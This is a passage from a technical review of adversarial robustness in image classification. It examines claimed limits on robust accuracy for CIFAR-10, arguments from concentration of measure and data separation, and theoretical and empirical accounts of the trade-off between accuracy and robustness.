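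Even the 70.7% is more than 3 points above the 67.49% ceiling. But each image takes at least 100 million network evaluations, and Chen and colleagues tested only 512 images, so the standard error is about 2 points. Both published certificates exceed the ceiling, but neither does so decisively. The main argument against the ceiling is mathematical.

A limit on all functions from images to labels cannot depend on how someone found the function, so it would have to cover Salman and colleagues' models even though some of them learned from extra images. Zhang and Sun could reply that their appendix requires any additional training data to count as part of the distribution, but Chen and colleagues used no extra data. It also doesn't matter that smoothing relies on sampling, since g itself is an ordinary function from images to labels.

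### The weaker limit that holds

The theorem about training is wrong, but the convolved Bayes error is still a valid lower bound on robust error, because the adversary can move each input to a random point in its ball. The resulting ceilings on robust accuracy are 90.76% for Moons and 90.34% for Chan. For the two normal classes, the ceiling is 83.15%, but the true maximum is 69.15%.

This limit is tighter for some data than for others. For the earlier example of alternating stripes of width ε, it is exact apart from a small effect at the ends. Every ball covers equal lengths of positive and negative stripes, so a random shift makes both labels equally likely, and the convolved Bayes error is 50%, the same as the lowest robust error. For photographs, random changes of at most two steps per colour value are much weaker than an attack, so the limit would probably rule out very little.

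Label uncertainty can therefore limit certified accuracy, and convolution is one correct way to bound the effect. But the CIFAR-10 calculation is not evidence that certified training has stalled because it is close to such a limit.

### Tolerating a small share of bad perturbations

In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) applied the same approach to a weaker requirement. A classifier is probabilistically robust at x if it labels x correctly and the probability that it gives a different label to a random point in the ball is at most κ. The tolerance κ must be below one half, and most of their experiments use 0.1.

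Under this requirement, an answer that differs from the majority answer within the ball always fails. This suggests replacing a classifier's answer at x with a vote among its answers at random points around x. Zhang and Sun tried this with 100 votes on four datasets and three training methods, and probabilistic robust accuracy rose in all twelve cases. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, from 76.07% to 81.38%, for a network trained with ordinary data augmentation. A network trained for probabilistic robustness improved only from 90.63% to 90.77%.

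They then related the tolerant requirement to the usual one. If the best classifier is probabilistically robust at an input, they showed, it is also fully robust there within a smaller radius. For an ℓ∞ ball in n dimensions, they give this radius as

smaller radius = ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

With κ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 80% of ε in one dimension and 55% in two, but only 0.05% in 3,072. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, that is about a thousandth of one step on the 0–255 scale, so no other 8-bit image lies within the radius. The general theorem behind the formula guarantees slightly less in two or more dimensions, because the formula also assumes that the boundary lies midway between two robust inputs.

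The smaller radius is tiny for images, so the ceiling on probabilistic robust accuracy is close to the ceiling on standard accuracy. The probabilistic ceiling also rises with κ, since a classifier that meets a strict tolerance also meets a looser one. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the numerical ceilings come from the first paper's margin formula, with the smaller radius in place of ε, so they have the same error.

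The two normal classes are another example of this. With ε = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the threshold at 0 is probabilistically robust for positive inputs above 0.4, because at most a tenth of the ball around each one lies below 0. The threshold's probabilistic robust accuracy is 1 − Φ(−0.6), or 72.57%. The margin formula at the smaller radius of 0.4 gives a ceiling of 72.05%, which is lower than this accuracy.

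Zhang and Sun report that the best trained network on CIFAR-10 came within 0.2 points of its ceiling, which puts the ceiling at about 91%. Ordinary classifiers may already exceed it. The best ones label 99.5% of unaltered test images correctly, so they would fall below 91% only if random changes of at most two steps per colour value made them fail the consistency requirement on more than 8% of images.

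Probabilistic robustness requires giving up less accuracy because it offers little protection against an adversary who searches for the worst change. Suppose the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights labels an input correctly by a margin of 160 · ε · m. Random noise would have to reach five standard deviations to change the answer, which happens less than once in a million tries. An adversary can shift the sum by 19 times the amount needed.

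## Whether small perturbations make real images ambiguous

The calculation behind the 67.49% ceiling is unsound, but the lowest possible error under attack could still be high for photographs. Uncertain labels alone add little to this minimum on CIFAR-10, because the best classifiers reproduce about 99.5% of the benchmark's labels on unaltered images. A high minimum would therefore mean that changes within the radius can often make images from different classes identical. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this is possible only if no colour value differs between the two images by more than 16 steps on the 0–255 scale.

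### Distances between differently labelled images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes grouped into nine broader ones). For every training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They repeated the search after replacing all labels with random ones. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

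| Dataset | Radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, real labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

With the real labels, every distance is larger than 2ε. The closest pair in CIFAR-10 differs by 54 steps in at least one colour value, more than three times 2ε, which is 16 steps. Distances from test images to training images are slightly larger. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of bad examples, such as three pictures that appear twice in Restricted ImageNet, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

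Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any classes separated in this way. It gives each point the label of the nearest image. Suppose images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, and an adversary moves one of them by less than r. The moved image is less than r from its starting point and more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier gives it the same label. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 27 steps, over three times the benchmark radius.

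A neural network can also represent such a classifier. When Yang and colleagues included the test images in the training data, a network reached 100.00% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.99% under attack. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

### What a separated sample leaves open

The theorem requires separation between all images that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution unless one assumes that the samples are representative of it.

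Their experiment with random labels shows how much depends on that assumption. Differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are still at least 0.125 apart, twice the distance an adversary could bridge, so the theorem applies and some classifier labels this sample perfectly under attack. But if each new image received one of ten labels at random, no classifier could label more than 10% of them correctly, even without an attack. So a sample can be separated even when the Bayes error is 90%, the highest possible for ten classes.

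The large distances partly reflect how far apart any two photographs are. In CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. Random labels have a larger effect on the smallest distance, reducing it from 0.212 to 0.125. Very similar images tend to share a class, which is some evidence that the classes are separated.

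A larger sample would not easily settle the question. Pairing each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with each of the 50,000 training images gives about 450 million pairs with different labels, and none of these pairs is close enough for an attack to make the two images identical. But finding no close pairs is weak evidence that the distribution has none, as with sample estimates from the pairing formula.

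### The argument from concentration of measure

Some researchers have argued that robust classifiers cannot exist in high dimensions, regardless of the distances between sampled points. They base this on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces any region of moderate size lies close to almost every point.

A sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions is a simple example. A random point on it has coordinates of typical size 1/√3072, or 0.018, so almost all points lie within a few hundredths of the equator that divides any two hemispheres. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a bound under which a hemisphere, enlarged by a distance ε, covers at least this share of an n-dimensional problem's sphere:

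covered share ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, at least 98.7% of the sphere lies in a given hemisphere or within ε of it. By an isoperimetric inequality, the same bound holds for any region that covers at least half the sphere. Suppose a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the sphere, and the inputs that truly belong to that class are spread evenly over the whole sphere. Then at least 98.7% of those inputs are either misclassified or within 0.05 of a point that the classifier labels differently, whatever the shape of the boundary.

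Images with values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, for which Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result. For an ℓ2 radius ε and a class that the classifier assigns to at most half the cube,

share misclassified or open to attack ≥ 1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 and with U = 1, the share is at least 93.4%. But U = 1 describes images of pure noise, and the bound guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 15. A class spread evenly over a slightly smaller cube, with sides of 0.999, has U = 21.6 in 3,072 dimensions, so the theorem gives no guarantee about it, even though it is hardly safer than a class spread over the whole cube. Photographs occupy a far smaller part of the cube, so the theorem does not show whether they are vulnerable.

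The bound is even weaker for ℓ∞ attacks because they limit how much each colour value can change. At 8/255 it is negative even for pure noise. For example, if a classifier only compares a single colour value with 0.5, an ℓ∞ adversary can change its output only when that value is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of noise images. An ℓ2 adversary with a radius of 0.5 can always change the output by applying the whole perturbation to that one value.

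Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having more pixels does not by itself make images more vulnerable. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the dimension and doubles the length of the image vector. Fooling the best classifier then takes exactly twice the ℓ2 change. In their experiments, adversarially trained classifiers were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST digits enlarged to almost the same dimension. The researchers suggest that this is because the photographs are more varied, which lowers U. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the norm and the radius, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

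*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds another objection. The real images of a class may be a tiny part of the region that a network assigns to that class. If those images all lie near the region's centre, they aren't close to its boundary, even though most of the region is.

### Estimating concentration from photographs

Mahloujifar and colleagues avoided assumptions about spheres and cubes by measuring concentration on real datasets. The method relies on a lemma that *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* restates. Under the true-label convention, an adversary succeeds whenever an input lies within ε of the classifier's error region, the set of inputs it mislabels. For all classifiers with a standard error of at least α,

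highest robust accuracy = 1 − smallest probability of a region of size α after enlarging it by ε

Mahloujifar and colleagues found that this limit was much higher than the robust accuracy of the best trained models, so concentration alone did not explain the models' errors.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness*, by Zhang and Evans, argues that the limit is too high because it ignores the labels. The region that grows least may be one that no sensible classifier would get wrong. The two normal classes with means −1 and +1 illustrate this if the true label is the sign of the input. Among regions with a probability of 5%, a tail grows least. Enlarging the tail above 2.28 by 0.5 raises its probability to 11%, but inputs in the tail are the easiest to classify. A realistic classifier makes its errors near 0, and enlarging a 5% region just above 0 by the same amount raises its probability to 29%.

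To exclude such unrealistic regions, Zhang and Evans used the human votes in CIFAR-10H. They scored each image as 1 minus the share of votes for the benchmark's label plus the largest share for any other label. An image with 90% of its votes for the benchmark's label and 10% for one other scores 0.2, and an image with its votes split evenly between those two labels scores 1. The average over all test images is below 0.1, but the images that leading robust models misclassify average between 0.17 and 0.23. Zhang and Evans therefore considered only error regions with an average score of at least 0.17.

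For classifiers with a standard error of at least 8%, this lowered the estimated limit at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 from 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time had 66% robust accuracy. With a standard error of 5%, the estimate fell only from 92.4% to 91.0%.

These figures are upper limits only for classifiers with the stated error rate on unaltered images, and ordinary classifiers have much lower error rates. The search for the region that grows least is also heuristic, so a better search could find one that grows less, which would raise the limits.

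In another experiment, Zhang and Evans measured the effect of ambiguous originals more directly by letting a robust classifier abstain on the 2% of test images with the highest uncertainty scores. Its standard accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%. If the attack had succeeded on every excluded image, accuracy under attack would have risen to 60.7%, so the attack had succeeded on most of them. But almost 40% of the remaining images were still vulnerable, and human labellers had largely agreed on most of those.

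### Robust classifiers that training does not find

If training reliably found a robust classifier whenever one existed, a trained classifier's high vulnerability to small perturbations would be good evidence that those perturbations make images ambiguous. Richardson and Weiss (2020) tested whether training does this in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, using images whose distribution they knew exactly.

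They started with real photographs of faces and with MNIST digits, divided into two classes, such as smiling and not smiling. They fitted a separate probability model to each class and drew new images from the models. Each model is a mixture of normal distributions that vary mainly along a few directions, with a little noise in all others. Because each model's density has a formula, they could compute the Bayes classifier for the new images. They made 12 face datasets and three digit datasets, and the Bayes classifier was close to 100% accurate on all of them.

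The Bayes classifier's robustness depended on the noise. If both classes have the same small amount of noise and their main directions of variation stay a distance d apart, the Bayes classifier withstands almost any change smaller than d/2, in any number of dimensions. If one class is much narrower than the other in some direction, the boundary can lie very close to the narrow class. For example, if the inputs are single numbers and the two classes have mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, the Bayes classifier assigns only the interval from −0.03 to 0.03 to the narrow class. A change of 0.05 can then move almost any input from that class out of the interval.

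Richardson and Weiss trained ordinary convolutional networks on the 15 datasets with equal noise, where the Bayes classifier is robust. All 15 networks were accurate but vulnerable. On the smiling dataset, fooling the Bayes classifier took an average ℓ2 change of 3.14, which visibly altered the face, while fooling the network took only 0.86, which was almost invisible. Using wider or deeper networks, or up to 1 million training images, made no significant difference.

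A support vector machine with a radial kernel did much better with the same training data. It compares a new image with stored training images, and its training favors a boundary far from both classes. Fooling it on the smiling dataset took an average change of 2.23. TRADES could make a network robust, but only at a setting that considerably reduced accuracy, even though a classifier that was both accurate and robust existed.

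An ordinary network can therefore be vulnerable even when the images it classifies are unambiguous. But the generated images were somewhat blurred and had only two classes, and Richardson and Weiss had made the noise equal in both. On pairs of real CIFAR-10 classes, the support vector machine was again harder to fool than the network, but its standard accuracy was 7% lower on average. Photographs may lack the symmetry that allowed a classifier to be both robust and accurate on the generated images.

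### A predicted plateau near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, approached the limit by extrapolation. They adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack from the size of the network, the number of images and the quality of the images. For synthetic images of perfect quality, one of the formulas becomes

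loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, while the constant 0.48 remains. With 366 million parameters and 500 million perfect images, the terms are 0.059, 0.099 and 0.48, so the constant makes up three quarters of the loss.

To convert loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line to the trained networks:

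accuracy under attack = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

The predicted plateau is 89.8%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.48. Their best network, which leads RobustBench, reaches 73.71%. They estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips, and hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network. At 10³⁰ operations, the formula with the published constants gives about 89%, and the curve has almost levelled off.

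The plateau is less certain than the fit to the trained networks. The best of these networks corresponds to a loss of about 0.7, so the estimate extends both the formula and the line well beyond the data. The line cannot hold at every loss, because it reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34. A different formula for the same experiments has a constant of 0.52, which puts the plateau at 86.8%. Both plateau estimates are for accuracy under a PGD attack, and accuracy under AutoAttack tends to be about 1 point lower.

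Whether the fit predicts a plateau also depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a simpler power law, without a constant term, to networks trained on one set of good synthetic images. It predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, whereas the two formulas with a constant imply that the loss on such images can never fall below about 0.55. Experiments at the scales they could run did not show which prediction is right. Even a real plateau would show the limit of this family of networks and this way of training them, not the adversarial Bayes error.

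### Altered images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether the altered images themselves helped cause the plateau. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people classified the altered versions of these images, rated their confidence as low or high, and then classified the originals. GPT-4, an AI model that accepts images, also classified the altered versions.

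The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the benchmark's label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the judges agreed on the same wrong class. For example, one altered image of a horse looked like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

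Changes of at most 8 steps per colour value can therefore alter what people see in a small photograph. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who found that small ℓ2 changes can also fool people on larger ImageNet photographs, especially if the attack targets a robust network. A robust network relies more on visible shapes and textures, so an attack has to change those to fool it.

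Invalid images still account for only 28% of the network's failures. The judges could recognise the other 1,902 images it got wrong, which make up 19% of the test set. Removing the invalid images from the benchmark raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% without any change to the network.

### What the human figure measures

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all of the other 7,371 images, which the network had classified correctly under attack. This gave an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% across all 10,000 images. That is close to the predicted plateau, which they treat as support for the prediction.

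The human figure assumes that people would classify all 7,371 images correctly, but nobody in the study classified them. If people would mislabel any, the figure is too high. A 3% error rate on these images would lower it to 88.2%. GPT-4 recognised 44% of the 2,629 images, so its figure is 85.31% if it is also assumed to classify all 7,371 correctly.

The attack also did not cause all of the human errors. People's accuracy on the altered images was about 25% lower than on the originals, so they also mislabelled at least 11% of the originals. Such errors account for at least 3 of the 9.5 points by which the human figure falls short of 100%.

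All three people were on the research team and knew the dataset well. Three people are too few to estimate how much people differ, and others might do better or worse. A broader panel could also change the number of invalid images, since one confident correct answer is enough to make an image valid.

The figure also does not compare people and networks under equal conditions, because AutoAttack chose each change to fool one particular network rather than people. Bartoldson and colleagues state in a footnote that their numbers do not measure how people would perform against an adversary targeting them. An attack designed for people could find more damaging changes within the same radius, and an attack on another network would produce different images.

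The 90.46% figure is not a limit for classifiers either. An altered horse photograph that looks like a dog to people may still contain enough information for a classifier to identify the horse. An error is unavoidable only if the adversary could also produce the same altered image from an original with a different label. That would require, for example, an original dog photograph within 16 steps of the original horse in every colour value, and Yang and colleagues found no pair of differently labelled CIFAR-10 images closer than 54 steps.

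## When the most accurate classifier is not the most robust one

If photographs of different classes are far apart, some classifier may be nearly perfect in both accuracy and robustness. Robust training would then lose accuracy only because it fails to find that classifier. If instead the most accurate classifier and the most robust one are different, even someone who knew the data distribution exactly would have to choose between them.

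### An exact definition

A trade-off exists at radius ε if no single classifier has both

standard error = Bayes error, and robust error = adversarial Bayes error at ε

The definition covers every possible function from inputs to labels, so it excludes accuracy lost because of too little data, too small a network or a poor training method. A gap between one classifier's standard and robust accuracy is not a trade-off in this sense either. The size of the trade-off is the standard error of the most robust classifier minus the Bayes error. If several classifiers are equally robust, this is the standard error of the most accurate one minus the Bayes error.

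### Unequal classes

The two normal classes with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1 have no trade-off at any radius below 1 if they are equally common. Suppose instead that 80% of inputs are positive. At a value x, the odds in favour of a positive label are then 4 · e²ˣ to 1, and the Bayes classifier answers "positive" when these odds exceed 1:

4 · e²ˣ > 1, or x > −½ · ln 4 = −0.69

A classifier with threshold c mislabels positive inputs below c and negative inputs above it, so

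standard error = 0.8 · Φ(c − 1) + 0.2 · Φ(−1 − c)

At c = −0.69 this is 0.8 · 0.045 + 0.2 · 0.379, or 11.2%.

As in the equal case, an adversary with a radius of 0.5 can move the means to −0.5 and +0.5, and the odds become 4 · eˣ to 1. The threshold with the lowest robust error is therefore −ln 4, or −1.39, and for any threshold

robust error = 0.8 · Φ(c − 0.5) + 0.2 · Φ(−0.5 − c)

At c = −1.39 this is 0.8 · 0.030 + 0.2 · 0.812, or 18.6%. The table compares the two thresholds, one in between, and a classifier that ignores its input.

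| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error | Positive inputs mislabelled without attack | Negative inputs mislabelled without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold −0.69 (most accurate) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 37.9% |
| Threshold −1 | 11.8% | 19.2% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| Threshold −1.39 (most robust) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 0.9% | 65.0% |
| Always "positive" | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 100% |

Under attack, the most accurate classifier does slightly worse than one that always answers "positive". The most robust classifier avoids this by accepting errors on much of the rarer class. The attack makes each input weaker evidence about its label, so the classifier has to rely more on how common the classes are. Moving the threshold only part of the way, to −1, gives about three quarters of the gain in robustness with a quarter of the loss in accuracy.

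*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result for two normal classes in any number of dimensions, with perturbations of ℓ2 size at most ε. If the class means are μ and −μ, the most robust classifier is the Bayes classifier for means multiplied by 1 − ε/‖μ‖. Shrinking the means has the same effect as making the classes more unequal in frequency. In the example, it turns odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 16 to 1. (The paper's own illustration mirrors this example, with 20% of inputs in the positive class.) When the classes are equally common, the odds stay at 1 to 1 for any ε below ‖μ‖, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust.

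They also proved that for any classifier, some threshold along the line between the means does at least as well on both errors. The thresholds from −1.39 to −0.69 therefore give the best possible combinations of the two errors, and no network or amount of training data can improve on them. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a region on one side of a flat boundary gains the least probability when enlarged by ε in every direction.

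With three classes, the change can be abrupt. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three normally distributed classes in a row, which make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. The Bayes classifier assigns a central interval to the middle class. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error, although its standard error is at least 30%.

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives a matching result for two unequal classes under an ℓ∞ limit, where the most robust classifier is again linear. But unequal classes cannot explain the accuracy that robust classifiers lose on CIFAR-10, because its classes all have the same number of images.

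### Unequal spread

Equally common classes can also produce a trade-off if some features vary much more than others. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best classifiers for this case under an ℓ2 limit. If the features are independent, both classifiers add up the features with these weights:

most accurate: weight = mean / variance

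most robust: weight = mean / (variance + τ)

τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the radius. The most robust classifier therefore treats every feature as if it were noisier than it is, and this has the largest effect on features with little noise of their own.

For example, one feature might have class means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1, and another might have class means −0.2 and +0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The first feature alone predicts the correct label 84% of the time, and the second 98%. The most accurate classifier gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, τ is about 0.85, and the most robust classifier gives the second feature only 0.43 times the weight of the first.

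| Classifier | Weight on second feature, relative to first | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 20 | 1.3% | 98.8% |
| Most robust | 0.43 | 13.9% | 29.4% |

The second feature predicts the label very well, but a change of 0.4 turns a typical positive value into a typical negative one. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is far larger here than with unequal classes, because the most robust classifier has to ignore most of the best evidence for the label.

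### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an even sharper conflict, in which the fragile evidence is spread over many features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and their argument has three premises:

- A strong feature equals y with probability p, which is at least one half, and equals −y otherwise.
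- There are also d weak features. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, independently of the others, where η is a small number of the order of 1/√d.
- The adversary may change every feature by at least 2η.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. If p is 0.95, the strong feature is much less accurate than this average.

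An adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the same adversary cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps 95% accuracy under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the advantages of both. Call an input consistent if its strong feature matches its label, and misleading if it does not. Let α be the probability that a classifier mislabels a consistent input, and β the probability that it mislabels a misleading one. Then

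standard error = p · α + (1 − p) · β

Now the adversary shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label and leaves the strong feature alone. The weak features of a positive input then follow exactly the distribution they have for negative inputs. A consistent positive input becomes indistinguishable from a misleading negative one, and the classifier labels it correctly only if it would have mislabelled that negative input. Averaged over both labels, the probability of this is β. In the same way, a misleading input comes to look like a consistent one with the opposite label, and the classifier labels it correctly with probability α. Therefore

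accuracy under this attack = p · β + (1 − p) · α

Because p is at least one half, each term here is at most p/(1 − p) times the term with the same letter in the standard error. If the standard error is at most δ, it follows that

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so any classifier with 99% standard accuracy, however complex, has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

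The conflict depends on the strong feature being uncertain. At p = 1 the bound imposes no limit, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature has perfect standard and robust accuracy at any radius below 1. When p is below 1, the unaltered features together can still make the label almost certain, so the Bayes error is close to zero. Robust accuracy is limited by the uncertainty that remains when only the strong feature can be trusted. A low Bayes error, such as the one implied by the best CIFAR-10 classifiers, therefore does not rule out a trade-off. A well-separated sample does not rule one out either. With 10,000 weak features, any two of 50,000 inputs would differ by about 4 or more in at least one feature, dozens of times the distance an adversary with a radius of 0.06 could bridge.

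The features a classifier uses depend on how it is trained. In a second theorem, Tsipras and colleagues considered a linear classifier with weak features slightly stronger than in the first theorem and p at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss sets all the weights on weak features to zero, so standard and robust accuracy are both p.

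### Fragile features in real images

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. With ordinary training, the classifier put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training limited it to pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by the radius. Ordinary training restricted to a few strongly correlated pixels made the classifier more robust than adversarial training did.

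They also trained CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture at several ℓ∞ radii. Ordinary training gave 92.20% standard accuracy, compared with 89.64% for adversarial training at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Mixing ordinary and altered images in equal parts at 8/255 raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.93% to 37.56%. On MNIST, adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 did not lower standard accuracy, which was 99.36% compared with 99.31% for ordinary training. These results show only what one way of training achieves, so a better classifier might still exist.

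Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested more directly whether networks rely on fragile features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels −1 and +1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary changes each image to make y · f(x) as small as possible. They call a feature non-robust if it is useful but not robustly useful.

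Their first experiment tried to remove such features from the CIFAR-10 training images. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the new image the original's label. Any feature the robust network does not use should then be unrelated to the label. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the normal test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

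| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the images rebuilt with the robust network was considerably robust, even though its training included no attacks. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on what the training images contain. This network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, so rebuilding the images had not removed every fragile feature or preserved every robust one.

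The second experiment kept only the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for every training image, altered the image within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the dataset looks almost entirely mislabelled. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog but is labelled "cat", and only the tiny alteration connects it to cats.

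Networks trained on these images still classified normal test images well above the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 63.3% when the new class was chosen at random. In a stricter version, the new class was always the next one in the list, so a network that had learned from what people see in the images would have misclassified normal ones. Yet accuracy was 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

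The alterations must therefore contain real information about the classes, which also explains why one network's adversarial examples often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the stricter dataset. The better an architecture then did on normal test images, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

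### Objections and the superposition account

Part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. If an alteration slightly strengthens a visible feature of the new class, a network can learn from that too. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. Their own control also suggests some leakage. When they used a robust network to make the alterations, the version with random classes still gave 25.2%. The stricter version gave only 5.8%, so leakage is not a plausible explanation for its 43.7%.

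Some adversarial examples do not rely on predictive features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them does not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are one cause of vulnerability.

The experiments support one premise of Tsipras and colleagues' argument for a trade-off, that images contain fragile features that are jointly predictive. They do not test the other premise, that the robust features leave the label uncertain. If robust features were enough to identify every image, a network could ignore the fragile ones without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a dataset on which ordinary training finds an accurate but vulnerable classifier, even though another classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

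Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition causes adversarial examples. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Most features are absent from most images, so the overlaps usually do little harm, but an adversary can activate many overlapping features at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and the adversary activates each of them by 0.1, the target's activation changes by 100 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.5, even though the target is unrelated to those features.

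To test this, they trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except that it dropped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so changing either vulnerability or superposition affected the other.

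Nobody can measure or control superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. This evidence is indirect, and it does not show that superposition makes a real image network vulnerable.

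Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled images. They propose that an alteration activates a mixture of features that are useful in themselves and only overlap with the target, so a network trained on such alterations still learns something about real images. The two accounts differ on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. If the fragile features are in the data, and the robust ones do not determine the label, every robust classifier must lose some accuracy. If the vulnerability comes from overlap, adversarial training reduces accuracy because it leaves the network room for fewer features, and a network with more room might avoid the loss.

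### Changing what robust error measures

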